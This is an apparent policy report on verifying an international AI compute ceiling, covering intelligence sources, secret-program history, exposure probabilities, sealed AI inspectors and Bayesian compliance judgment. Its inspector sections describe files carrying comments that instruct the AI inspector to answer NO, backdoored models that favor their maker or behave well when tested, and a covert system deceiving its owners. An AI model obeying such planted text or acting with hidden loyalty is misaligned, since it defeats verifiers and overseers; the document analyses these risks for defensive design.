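Financial records can reveal that a shell company is renting chips or that an obscure institute is paying very high salaries. Auditors can also check whether a declared developer's income and spending add up. Owners can forge documents, though Baker and colleagues point out that this is riskier when the accounting staff can report it. Financial monitoring works better on companies than on governments. At the costs given earlier, a hidden 130 MW data center would cost about $5 billion. American intelligence agencies spend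 roughly $100 billion a year and publish little more than the total, so a project of that size could be hidden in their budget.

Intercepted calls and emails can show what people planned and feared. A project can avoid interception by keeping sensitive conversations off the network. Mulligan describes another countermeasure, in which a state uses AI to produce ten fake calls for every real one. Only someone inside the organization could then tell eavesdroppers which calls were real.

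Mulligan, a former CIA officer, thinks human sources will remain valuable because they can report what leaders intend and what is stored on computers with no outside connection. He expects some AI researchers to cooperate because they care more about the danger of the technology than about national rivalry. But informants sometimes invent information for money, and AI now helps them keep a false story consistent and forge documents. Cameras with facial recognition also make secret meetings more dangerous.

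Scher also suggests sting operations. An undercover inspector could pose as a recruiter for a covert project and see which researchers or chip owners accept. This might deter private groups, but it would reveal little about a state that recruits only people it has already vetted.

An international inspectorate would probably rely on national intelligence agencies rather than do its own spying. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies, and that an international body with its own spies would expose states to new risks. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty creates an office to receive national intelligence, but also requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. An American agency with a source inside a Chinese project would be very unlikely to submit a report on those terms. The draft promises to keep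 whistleblowers' names secret, but the details of a report may identify its author. The parties would need to exempt such material from the sharing requirement, though each would then suspect the other of getting information it couldn't see.

### How secret weapons programs came to light

The table compares six secret programs. The figures are approximate, and historians disagree about some of them.

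| Program | People involved | Years hidden from rivals | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States, 1942–45 | About 125,000 at its peak | Almost none from the Soviet Union, three from Germany and Japan | Spies; Germany and Japan learned of it from the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons, expanded from 1973 | Tens of thousands | About 16 | A scientist who defected in 1989 |
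| Iraqi uranium enrichment, about 1982–91 | Several thousand | About 9 | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | No reliable public count | About 2 from the start of construction | An exile group announced it in 2002; Western agencies may have known earlier |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | No reliable public count | At most about 3 | Western intelligence; public in 2009 |
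| Syrian reactor, about 2001–07 | No reliable public count | About 6 | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence |

Three of the six stayed hidden for about six years or more, far longer than the covert project in the earlier example needs to break out. The dates depend on what counts as hidden. Western governments suspected the Soviet program after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but they didn't know how large it was until the defection ten years later. Iran had been working on enrichment since the 1980s, long before it began building Natanz.

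A program's size was a poor guide to how long it stayed secret. The Manhattan Project was the largest of the six, yet the Soviet Union had sources in the British and American programs almost from the start, some of whom spied out of political conviction. The Soviet biological program was also very large, but its staff found it hard to leave the country or contact foreigners.

People and documents often provided information that sensors couldn't. American analysts had seen the Syrian building in satellite images, but couldn't identify it as a reactor until they saw photographs from inside. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A verifier could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing, although companies now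 keep so much of their research secret that the signal would be weak.

A list like this leaves out undiscovered programs, so it makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives reasons to think that few nuclear programs are missing. Nuclear weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid, as South Africa's did in 1993. The deterrence argument is weaker for AI, because a government could use a forbidden model for research, planning or espionage without telling anyone.

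### The chance of exposure over time

Suppose that a covert project has a 20 percent chance each year of being exposed, meaning that the verifier gets evidence strong enough to act on. The chance that this happens within *n* years is

1 − 0.8^n.

This gives a 67 percent chance of exposure within five years and an 89 percent chance within ten. But in the earlier example, where breakout comes after 30 months and a response takes eight months, exposure has to come by month 22, and the chance of that is only 34 percent. Insiders therefore protect much better against slow projects than against fast ones.

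The result also depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose the 20 percent applies to a project with 500 staff who are all equally likely to expose it, independently. Each person then has about a 1 in 2,240 chance of doing so in a given year. The table applies that same chance to projects with different numbers of staff.

| Staff | Exposed within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
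|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 50 | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |

Fifty people working for ten years run the same risk of exposure as 500 working for one. A project that needs only ten people, perhaps because AI does most of the work, would probably stay hidden for decades unless something else gave it away. Better reporting channels and rewards would help, but less against small projects. If they doubled each person's chance of exposing the project, the chance of exposure within ten years would rise from 36 to 59 percent for a staff of 100, but only from 4 to 9 percent for a staff of ten.

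The chance that any one insider reports the project would vary with the size of the group. A small group is easier to vet and watch, which lowers that chance, although each member knows more and can give better evidence. Nobody has measured the chance for AI projects, and it can't be estimated from Beri and Baker's data.

Some projects will also be much better at keeping secrets than others. Suppose half of them have a 35 percent yearly chance of exposure and half have 5 percent. The average is still 20 percent, but 69 percent of projects would be exposed within ten years, compared with 89 percent if every project had a 20 percent chance, because the careless ones are caught early. About 98 percent of the projects still hidden after ten years would be careful ones, and their average chance of exposure in the eleventh year would be about 6 percent.

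## Using AI systems as inspectors

The verifier of a ceiling would collect far more material than its staff could examine, including satellite images, shipping records, code and the logs of millions of chips. AI could sort through it. Governments might also let an AI system read secrets they would never show a foreign inspector. Scher expects automated checks to be the best way to monitor declared organizations, with people reviewing material only when needed.

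### Jobs that AI could take over

AI has already been used to search satellite images on a large scale. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had used it to find ships in images of coastal waters and had compared the results with the positions that ships broadcast. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from the public tracking data. A verifier could similarly compare the buildings AI finds with the register of declared data centers, although a ship at sea is much easier to recognize than a data center among factories. Customs services also use software to pick suspicious shipments out of trade records. They use it mostly to find tax fraud and ordinary smuggling, so it has been tested little against a government that controls the customs service.

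Reviewing code is harder. Scher proposes that AI screen the code, experiment logs and research documents of organizations that could plausibly do forbidden research. The AI might report only that some code contains a new training algorithm, without showing the code to anyone. This screening would be especially useful for code running on large monitored clusters. A covert project could develop a better training method on a few hidden chips but might need a declared data center to use it at full scale, and the screening could detect the method there.

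The closest public trial was a contest held in 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams' AI systems searched real open-source software for security flaws that the organizers had planted. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four fifths, and 18 others that were already in the software. Forbidden research would be harder to recognize, because a program can often prove that a security flaw exists by making the software crash, while whether a training method is new is partly a matter of judgment.

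AI could also look for contradictions in declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that the IAEA, with tips from other states, discovered that North Korea had submitted false reports. North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but the agency's samples pointed to several occasions. An AI system could check whether a developer's declared training runs fit its electricity bills, staff lists and repair records. Testers would first need to try the system on sets of documents in which they had planted contradictions.

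AI systems could also keep watch between inspections. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections and other checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, little more than two per facility, and relies on cameras and seals the rest of the time. In a data center, Scher proposes using classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, to check every request to the models and everything they produce. AI companies already use classifiers to catch banned uses, so adding forbidden research would be fairly easy. Proving to a rival that the classifier checks every request would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running the classifier on a trusted cluster for a sample of requests.

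### The sealed inspector

The most distinctive proposal is an AI inspector that reads secret files in a sealed room, gives one agreed answer and keeps no memory of what it read. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe a general design of this kind. One of their examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely. A model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only YES or NO. For a ceiling, the procedure might be:

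1. The two sides agree on the model, the question, the files it may read and the answers it may give.
2. They load the model onto a computer with no outside connection, in a room that blocks radio signals.
3. The host loads its secret files, such as the code that a declared data center used for training.
4. The model reads them and chooses an answer. A separate, much simpler program blocks anything that isn't on the agreed list.
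5. The two sides cut the power, which clears the computer's working memory. The computer has no other place to store what the model read, and the model's weights don't change.

An information barrier for warheads works similarly, but it compares a measurement with a fixed standard. A language model could answer questions that can't be reduced to a formula, such as whether a file describes a forbidden kind of experiment. It also has an advantage over a human inspector because its record of what it inspected can be erased.

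The inspector can only judge the files it receives, so the host might give it a harmless decoy. At a monitored data center, the verifier can compare the hashes of the files with those that the network taps or chips recorded when the code ran. An undeclared site may have no such record, and the sealed inspector would be of little use until people had searched the building.

Both sides would have to trust several parts of the system.

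| What they must trust | How they could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Agree on the data and code, re-run parts of the training, test the result | Tests may miss a habit that appears only in rare cases |
| The exact copy | Each side computes a hash of the weights before use | The hash identifies the model but doesn't show that it is sound |
| The hardware | Compare images of the chips with their blueprints, take spare machines apart | A full check of an advanced chip may destroy it |
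| The question | Fix the wording in advance and try it on known cases | The host may satisfy the wording and still break the rule |
| The output channel | Allow only listed answers, at a fixed time | Many answers add up, and power use or radio signals may leak more |

The fixed time matters because the length of a delay can convey information. A computer that could answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments could reveal about as much through its timing as through ten extra yes-or-no answers.

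Hardware may be the hardest part to agree on. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both trusted, though each side felt it could trust its own. The parties could therefore run the same inspector on two computers, one built by each side, and compare the answers. AI chips don't always reproduce a result exactly, but Baker and colleagues identify six causes, including differences between kinds of hardware, and think fairly simple methods can remove all of them. A mismatch would then point to a fault or tampering.

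### What prototypes can do

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system with some of these features. They ran three small language models on an H100 using confidential computing. Like a workload certificate, the system's signed record ties an answer to a particular model, file and set of instructions without revealing the file. Signing added less than 0.2 percent to the running time.

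Duddu and He also tested whether hostile questions could make the models repeat protected details. Without defenses, the models did so in 49 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. Extra training and a second model that screened the answers reduced the rate to between 0 and 4 percent. These models answered in free text, so an inspector limited to YES and NO would have less opportunity to leak. But Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that infer secrets from signals such as power use. A rival state would worry about both the manufacturer and these attacks.

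Shumailov and colleagues add that the H100 and H200 have no built-in way to guarantee that a model retains nothing, so operators would have to isolate the chips and switch them off between uses. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, skeptics of an international slowdown cite the lack of robust protection against leaks as a reason it would be unworkable.

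An inspector must also be accurate. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle about coloring networks. It was correct only 35 percent of the time. Current models are far more capable, so the score is weak evidence of what an inspector could do now. But the model did better at writing a program to check the solution than at checking it directly. A sealed inspector could likewise write small tests and run them on the host's code inside the room.

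### A model that favors its maker

Whoever trains the inspector could teach it to approve their own files, perhaps only when the files contain a secret marker. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to respond to a similar trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Ordinary tests are unlikely to show whether an inspector has been trained this way. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current tests can show how a model tends to behave.

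One reply is to build the inspector jointly, with each side vetting the training data and re-running parts of the training. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for Chinese and American scientists to work out together how to run independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman proposes joint audits of the motives of AI systems that control police or military force, and the parties could audit an inspector in the same way. But a hidden marker could be a single odd phrase in an enormous training set, and either side might insert one without the other noticing.

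It may be safer for each side to use its own model as an inspector, with an American model examining Chinese files and a Chinese model examining American ones. Uppsala University (2026) found that the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of the bilateral treaties in its dataset, whereas multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors much more often. With its own model, the United States would have little reason to fear that the inspector was secretly loyal to China. China wouldn't need to trust the American model with its secrets, as long as the room and the output channel were secure. China would still need protection against false accusations, so a YES from the model should only start an investigation.

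### Files written to fool the inspector

The host controls what the inspector reads, so it can write files that mislead the inspector. It might give a forbidden training method a harmless name, or add a comment instructing the inspector to answer NO. If the host has a copy of the inspector, it can try thousands of disguises in private until one works. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that openly available models have this problem. The parties must therefore balance letting the host examine the inspector against stopping the host from practicing on it.

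They could partly resolve it by approving a pool of different models and choosing among them at random just before each inspection. If the host's best disguise fools three of ten models and the parties pick two, the chance that it fools both is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7 percent. They could also remove comments and rename variables before the models read the code. The verifier could instead keep its own inspector's weights secret, but then only the room and the output channel would protect the host.

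### Errors at scale and shared blind spots

As with polygraph screening, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose that declared organizations make 500,000 code changes a day and the inspector wrongly flags one in 1,000. At half an hour each, clearing the 500 daily false alarms would take about 31 people working full time.

The verifier could reduce this workload by flagging only the most suspicious changes, because a serious project would make many forbidden ones. If a project makes 200 forbidden changes and the inspector has a 2 percent chance of catching each, the inspector has a 98 percent chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a disguise that hides one change may well hide the others.

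Adding a second AI inspector helps less if it tends to miss the same violations as the first. If each inspector misses 10 percent of violations, together they will miss 1 percent when their errors are independent, but 5 percent when the other also misses half of the violations that one misses. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably aren't independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

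This weakens an otherwise attractive idea from Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours. He suggests rival groups could each train a model to predict events accurately, examine its inner workings to find what it represents as true, and compare answers. Agreement between rivals would convince people who couldn't check the models themselves, but it would be less convincing if the models had all learned the same mistake. Inspectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as one that reads code and one that receives only power measurements, should share fewer mistakes than two language models reading the same files.

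### Planted violations and human confirmation

The verifier can plant violations to measure how much an inspector misses. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and with undercover tests. In 2015 American testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that would have been hard to learn from ordinary screening.

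To test a sealed inspector, the verifier could prepare sets of files that each contain a disguised violation and mix them with the host's sets. The host could add strange but lawful sets to measure false alarms. If the inspector caught 270 of 300 planted violations, its detection rate for violations of that kind would probably be between 86 and 93 percent. Giving two inspectors the same planted violations would show how often both miss the same one. But these tests cover only the tricks the testers thought of, and an inspector with a hidden loyalty might recognize a test and behave well during it.

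People would still have to confirm any serious finding. Georgetown Security Studies Review, discussing the treaty that bans biological weapons, argues that AI should support human judgment and never be the main judge of compliance. If the inspector is sealed, someone must see part of the secret to confirm a finding. The inspector could first identify the suspicious file to the host alone, so that the host has a chance to explain it. If the explanation failed, a few people from both sides could examine that file under managed access. Confirmation protects the host from false accusations, but it can't correct a false NO, since nobody would look at the file again. The verifier should therefore have people review a random sample of cleared files.

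### When the inspector needs forbidden abilities

An inspector needs to understand AI research well to recognize a new training method in unfamiliar code. Scher suggests that an agreement might keep code below 5 percent of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. An AI system that inspects code well would probably break both rules. The parties could exempt it, but they would then have to guard a model that is useful for the research they had banned.

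Exempting an AI inspector from the ceiling itself would be much worse. Someone would have to train the forbidden model, and the verifier would then have to send copies to the countries it inspects, where a host might steal one. The parties would also have to trust answers from a system they had banned partly because people might be unable to control it.

An AI inspector below the ceiling may be good enough for most work, because recognizing a method is usually easier than inventing it and the inspector can read the finished code and the experiment logs. It can also spend more time on a task than an ordinary user's model, although extra time and tools add to its abilities and could push it over the ceiling. Lawful developers would have no stronger model to disguise their files with, but a covert project that had already crossed the ceiling might use its model to write code whose real purpose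 no permitted inspector could detect. Against such a project, the verifier would have to rely more on evidence that code can't easily change, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity they use.

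## Whether superhuman AI favors hiding or finding

A covert project that had crossed the ceiling could use its forbidden model to conceal itself, an advantage that secret nuclear programs did not get from enriched uranium. But AI also helps the people searching, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. Most claims about how well a superhuman system could hide a data center are conjecture, because no one has observed an attempt.

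### The case for the hider

Employees are a covert project's weakest point because any of them may talk, but AI could do much of their work. With the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, 50 people could do the work of 600. At the exposure rate assumed earlier, the smaller staff would cut the chance that someone exposes the project within ten years from 93 to 20 percent. Mulligan accepts that human spies become less valuable as fewer people have access to secrets.

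The host could also watch the remaining staff more closely. Mulligan quotes the columnist David Ignatius on cameras whose recordings last forever, which let a security service retrace the movements of a suspected spy and his source long afterward. AI can retrace movements without human analysts, and the same method would work equally well on a technician who once met a foreign inspector.

A hidden cluster could supply a great deal of labor. A comment in *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that running a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of one H100. If so, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could do the thinking of 20,000 people. But estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by factors of thousands. Chips used to plan the concealment also aren't available for training, and AI would replace researchers long before it replaced the technicians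 who swap failed parts.

AI could also help a violator keep its cover story consistent. A project with 200 documents, such as invoices, shift logs and repair records, has 19,900 pairs that might contradict each other. People rarely check every pair, but software can, and it can also coach each engineer for an interview. But it can't easily alter the copies that foreign suppliers and banks hold.

The hider can also hide the truth among false leads. In 2019, War on the Rocks described "fog of war machines", automated planners that confuse an opponent with misleading data. Software for detecting fakes would probably help little, because it has to learn from genuine examples, and the hider can spoil those by adding signs of fakery to its real messages. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, a 2026 report from the research organization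 RAND suggests that such machines may help hiders more than finders. That report is about warfare, where a deception may only need to last for hours or days, while a covert project would have to keep one going for years.

A superhuman AI researcher might also get the same capability from fewer chips, which would make the site harder to find by almost every method. In an online discussion of *AI 2040* started by the AI Futures Project, one commenter asks how a deal could last once both governments knew an extremely efficient method, since each could secretly run many superintelligent systems. Another doubts that a small laboratory would find such a method and claims, without citing a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

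### The case for the searcher

A site with 20,000 H100s draws about 26 MW and turns nearly all of it into heat, however good its cover story. AI can choose a better place to hide that heat, such as a working smelter, but can't eliminate it. Physical decoys also cost more than fake messages. A building that wasted 26 MW to imitate the real site would use about $16 million of electricity a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government could afford several, but inspectors could visit each one and rule it out.

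States that keep to the ceiling would hold most of the world's chips, so they could devote far more computing to the search than the covert project has in total. They can also search archived satellite images and intercepted messages again as their software improves, so a hider has to defeat future methods of analysis as well as present ones. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, quotes a similar warning from an American standards agency that an adversary could store encrypted data now and decrypt it once quantum computers are good enough.

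One mistake may expose a project. Mulligan gives the example of a spy who glues a memory card into a paper cup and leaves it as litter. If he sets the cup down carefully instead of tossing it, an AI surveillance system may detect this. A security service can't investigate every piece of litter, but it can investigate every piece dropped by someone it already suspects. A verifier could likewise look more closely at any warehouse connected to a missing AI researcher.

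Small changes in the risk of a mistake at each step can greatly change the chance that a secret project is exposed. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it. The chance of exposure over ten years is 63 percent. If AI planning cuts the risk per step to 1 in 100,000, the ten-year chance falls to 10 percent. If AI analysis instead raises the risk per step to 1 in 1,000, exposure is almost certain.

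Pruet and colleagues think AI could cause secrets to come out sooner and also make a rival's secrets harder to learn. A model in a small data center might work out what another country is trying to conceal, while the model's work remained almost invisible from outside. AI might even infer from ministers' public behavior what they said in a closed meeting. Such inferences could help a verifier decide where to look, but a prediction that ministers have approved a covert project isn't evidence that they did.

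Researchers have measured only parts of this contest. Searchers have used software to find ships missing from public tracking data and flaws planted in code. Smugglers have also had success, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 publication from the Australian Department of Defence, describes AI as better and much faster than people at finding things in clutter, but easy to fool. None of this evidence comes from a trial of AI-assisted hiders against AI-assisted searchers.

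### A model from nuclear proliferation

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a similar contest, which they call a technological arms race for "(in)visibility". They score hiding and detection separately. The hiding score covers technologies that make a secret bomb program easier, such as AI that replaces expert knowledge and 3D printers that make centrifuge parts. It starts at 20, grows quickly and levels off at 120. The detection score starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve their detection methods after a crisis.

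The hider's lead is the hiding score minus the detection score, so it starts at −30. It determines the chance that the world detects a secret program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × lead)).

The 0.1 is the minimum chance of detection, since discovery is always possible. The chance is 98 percent when the hider is 10 points behind and 12 percent when the hider is 10 points ahead, so it drops sharply as the hider overtakes the finder.

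Allison and Herzog assume that states worldwide start 0.05 secret programs a year, or one every 20 years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of missing a program and summing over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts, R. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

The six scenarios combine three growth rates for hiding with two programs for improving detection. The usual program adds 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The "moonshot" program adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The percentages in the table come from the study, and the overtaking times follow from its formulas.

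| Scenario | Hiding score first doubles in about | Usual upgrades: hider overtakes after | Chance of an undetected attempt in 10 years | Moonshot: hider overtakes after | Chance of an undetected attempt in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 10.3 years | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 7.2 years | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 1.4 years | 32% |

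The moonshot works very well against slow growth in hiding, but in the fastest scenario it delays the hider's lead by only about four months. In that scenario, an upgrade's timing matters more than its size, because the hiding score has already reached 105 by year 3 and a 5-point upgrade that year changes almost nothing.

Allison and Herzog also consider what happens if a large lead tempts more states to try, which could raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold. The chance of an undetected attempt then rises to 76 percent in the fastest scenario, or 59 percent with the moonshot. In the middle scenario it rises from 23 to 30 percent, and in the slowest it stays at 16 percent.

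### How far the results depend on assumptions

The 33 percent is the chance that some state starts a secret program within ten years and escapes detection. A program that starts in that scenario has about an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, because the expected number of attempts is 0.5 and the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.4. With the rate of attempts fixed, the chance of an undetected attempt can't exceed 36 percent however fast hiding improves.

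The hider's eventual lead is an assumption of the model. The hiding score can reach 120, while the detection score stops at 59 with the usual upgrades and 82 with the moonshot, so the growth rate determines only when hiding overtakes detection. Allison and Herzog tried limits on the hiding score from 100 to 140, all above the best detection score. In their most reassuring scenario, hiding overtakes detection four months after the ten-year period ends. If the model ran for another ten years without further upgrades, the chance of an undetected attempt would rise from 0.3 percent to about 35 percent.

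The growth rates aren't measurements of hiding either. The slowest is based on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the middle one on the growth in transistors on a chip, and the fastest on a claim that some AI capabilities double every seven months. Doubling a model's test score doesn't necessarily double a state's ability to conceal a building.

Other inputs are also uncertain. For the rate of attempts, Allison and Herzog assume that ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of starting a program. They compare this with the secret programs uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any still hidden. At today's assumed gap, the formula gives a detection chance above 99.99 percent, far above the IAEA's 90 percent goal that they used to set the formula.

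The model also assumes each program faces only one chance of detection. If the 10 percent floor applied every year, a program that ran for ten years would have a 65 percent chance of being found, even if the hider were far ahead. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but in their formula that change lowers the expected number of undetected attempts by only about 6 percent. They describe the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast, and its percentages shouldn't be used to judge a real agreement.

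### What carries over to AI

Companies improve AI every few months, but Allison and Herzog warn that promising detection software may sit unused for years because of concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and slow testing. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same delays unless its treaty let technical staff update their methods without new negotiations.

The model's explanation for why hiders improve applies less well under a ceiling. In the model, states get better at hiding partly because companies keep selling better AI, and a ceiling would stop that for everyone who obeys it. When hiding improves very fast, Allison and Herzog recommend limiting the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb. A ceiling would be a strict form of that limit.

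But a covert AI project could restart that growth for itself. Allison and Herzog treat AI as a tool for human weapon designers and leave out superintelligence that pursues its own goals. To apply to the ceiling, their model would need a hiding score that rises slowly for everyone until one project crosses the ceiling, then faster for that project alone. There is no data on how much faster.

### Submarines and faster sensing

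Better sensing could defeat concealment that has worked for decades, such as that of nuclear-armed submarines. The United States, Britain, France and Russia keep nuclear missiles on submarines because rivals can't reliably find them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the field would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected when that submarine retired.

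This could plausibly happen through better magnetic detection. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors can detect very faint disturbances, but they have to be kept extremely cold. Materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would make such sensors easier to use at sea. AI could help discover these materials, separate a submarine's signal from background noise, and combine it with other kinds of evidence. Pruet and colleagues report promising work on the materials but no confirmed breakthrough, and their tenfold speedup is an illustration, not a forecast.

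A hidden data center has a similar weakness, because its owner designs it against the sensors of one period but may need to hide it for decades. Unlike a submarine, it also can't move. But AI that sped up science tenfold might well be above the ceiling. If so, states that obeyed the ceiling wouldn't have it, but a covert project might, and could use it to improve concealment. Pruet and colleagues also list coatings that absorb radar and infrared radiation among possible breakthroughs. The submarine example therefore favors the searcher only if permitted AI is good enough to improve the sensors.

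### Who has the better AI

Until a covert project crosses the ceiling, both sides can use models of the same quality, but the searchers can run many more copies. If they devoted 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents to the search, they would have 200,000, ten times as many as the covert project in the example. The project also needs most of its chips for training.

The searchers' real advantage would be smaller than their lead in chips. A cheating state could use permitted AI on its declared chips to plan its concealment, because forging invoices takes no forbidden capability. If the ceiling also limits the computing a model may use on one task, extra chips mostly let the searchers examine more material, not reason better about it. A thousand copies of a model can compare every invoice with every shipping record, but that comparison can't reveal a site that left no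 trace in either.

Once a secret project crosses the ceiling, it may have a better model than the searchers do. Its first forbidden model might be only slightly better than a permitted one, but the project could use each model to help build the next, while the searchers' models stayed at the ceiling. In time, its models might find flaws in monitoring devices that no permitted model could find, or reduce the number of chips the project needed.

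A better model could also plan further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in which a move looks good until someone works out enough of the steps that follow. For example, a hider might plant evidence that leads to an embarrassing inspection of a harmless military site, which would make the next inspection request harder to approve. If permitted models couldn't plan far enough ahead to recognize the trap, running more copies of them might not help.

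A hypothetical example shows why early detection is so important. Suppose a covert project crosses the ceiling after 30 months. The chance of exposing it is 20 percent a year before the crossing and 2 percent a year afterward, because its AI is then better at hiding it. The verifier has a 43 percent chance of exposing the project before it crosses. Ten more years of searching raise the total chance to only 53 percent, compared with 94 percent if the yearly chance had stayed at 20 percent. Doubling the yearly chance before the crossing would raise the total from 53 to 77 percent, while doubling it afterward would raise the total only to 62 percent. A late discovery is also less useful, because the project may already be too powerful to stop.

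The verifier should therefore spend heavily on finding projects while they are still buying equipment, hiring people and training on permitted models. Evidence from that period could still expose a project later. A superhuman system might try to break into the verifier's archives and alter this evidence, so the verifier should keep offline copies in several countries.

### What would change the conclusion

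Early detection would matter somewhat less if the ceiling were far below the level at which AI gets much better at deception. A project that crossed the ceiling would then have to go through several generations of models before reaching that level, which would give searchers time to find it. Early detection would also matter somewhat less if dangerous capabilities always needed very large sites, because even a project with an excellent cover story would have to explain the power they use and the heat they give off.

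Very efficient training methods would favor hiding. If an actor could cross the ceiling with only a few hundred chips, its preparations might leave too little evidence to find. Early detection would still be valuable, but the verifier could no longer count on it.

The hider might also lose control of its AI. A system that deceived its owners could hide from the verifier more effectively than they intended, or expose the project by doing something conspicuous. The verifier could not plan on either outcome.

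Exercises could replace some of this conjecture. One team could use the best permitted AI to design a fictional covert data center, create its paper trail, and simulate its satellite images and power records. Another team could search for it, first with the same AI and then with progressively weaker models. If the searchers did almost as well with much weaker models, the physical evidence would seem to matter more than an AI lead. If their success fell sharply, the verifier would have even more reason to find a project before it crossed the ceiling.

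## Judging compliance from incomplete evidence

A verifier is more likely to find indirect evidence, such as an unusually warm warehouse, 3,000 missing chips and a tip from a former employee, than the forbidden model itself. Each piece of evidence may have an innocent explanation. The verifier has to judge how likely a violation is and decide what to do, knowing that a false accusation could end the agreement.

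### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It starts from the prior, the probability of a violation before the evidence came in. It also uses how often the verification method catches real violations and how often it wrongly flags compliant actors.

Suppose the prior is 5 percent, and the method catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant actors. The probability that an alarm is true is

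(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

Among 2,000 such cases, 100 are violations. The method flags 90 of them, along with 95 of the 1,900 compliant cases, so 90 of its 185 alarms are correct. About 0.6 percent of the cases it does not flag (10 of 1,815) are violations.

As with polygraph screening, an alarm is more likely to be false than true because the innocent far outnumber the guilty. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows how much this depends on the prior, with an example about software that detects AI-written essays. If one essay in 100 is by AI, and a detector catches 95 percent of those essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, only 16 percent of its alarms are correct. If half the essays are by AI, 95 percent of its alarms are correct.

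The prior matters just as much when judging compliance with a ceiling, and rival governments will have different priors. The table shows the same method applied to three priors.

| Probability of a violation beforehand | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 89% | 4% |

Two governments can see the same alarm, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to act on it if they began with different estimates of how likely a violation was. There is no agreed way to set this prior. A state's past conduct, its motives and the effect of the law are all relevant. Scher informally estimates that banning frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That might justify a low prior for companies, but a government that orders a covert project has little to fear from its own courts.

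The weight of a clean result also depends on whether the 90 percent detection rate still applies when someone is hiding a project. If the method catches only 30 percent of well-concealed projects, a clean result lowers the probability of a violation only from 5 percent to 3.7 percent. Nobody has measured how often satellite searches detect deliberately concealed projects.

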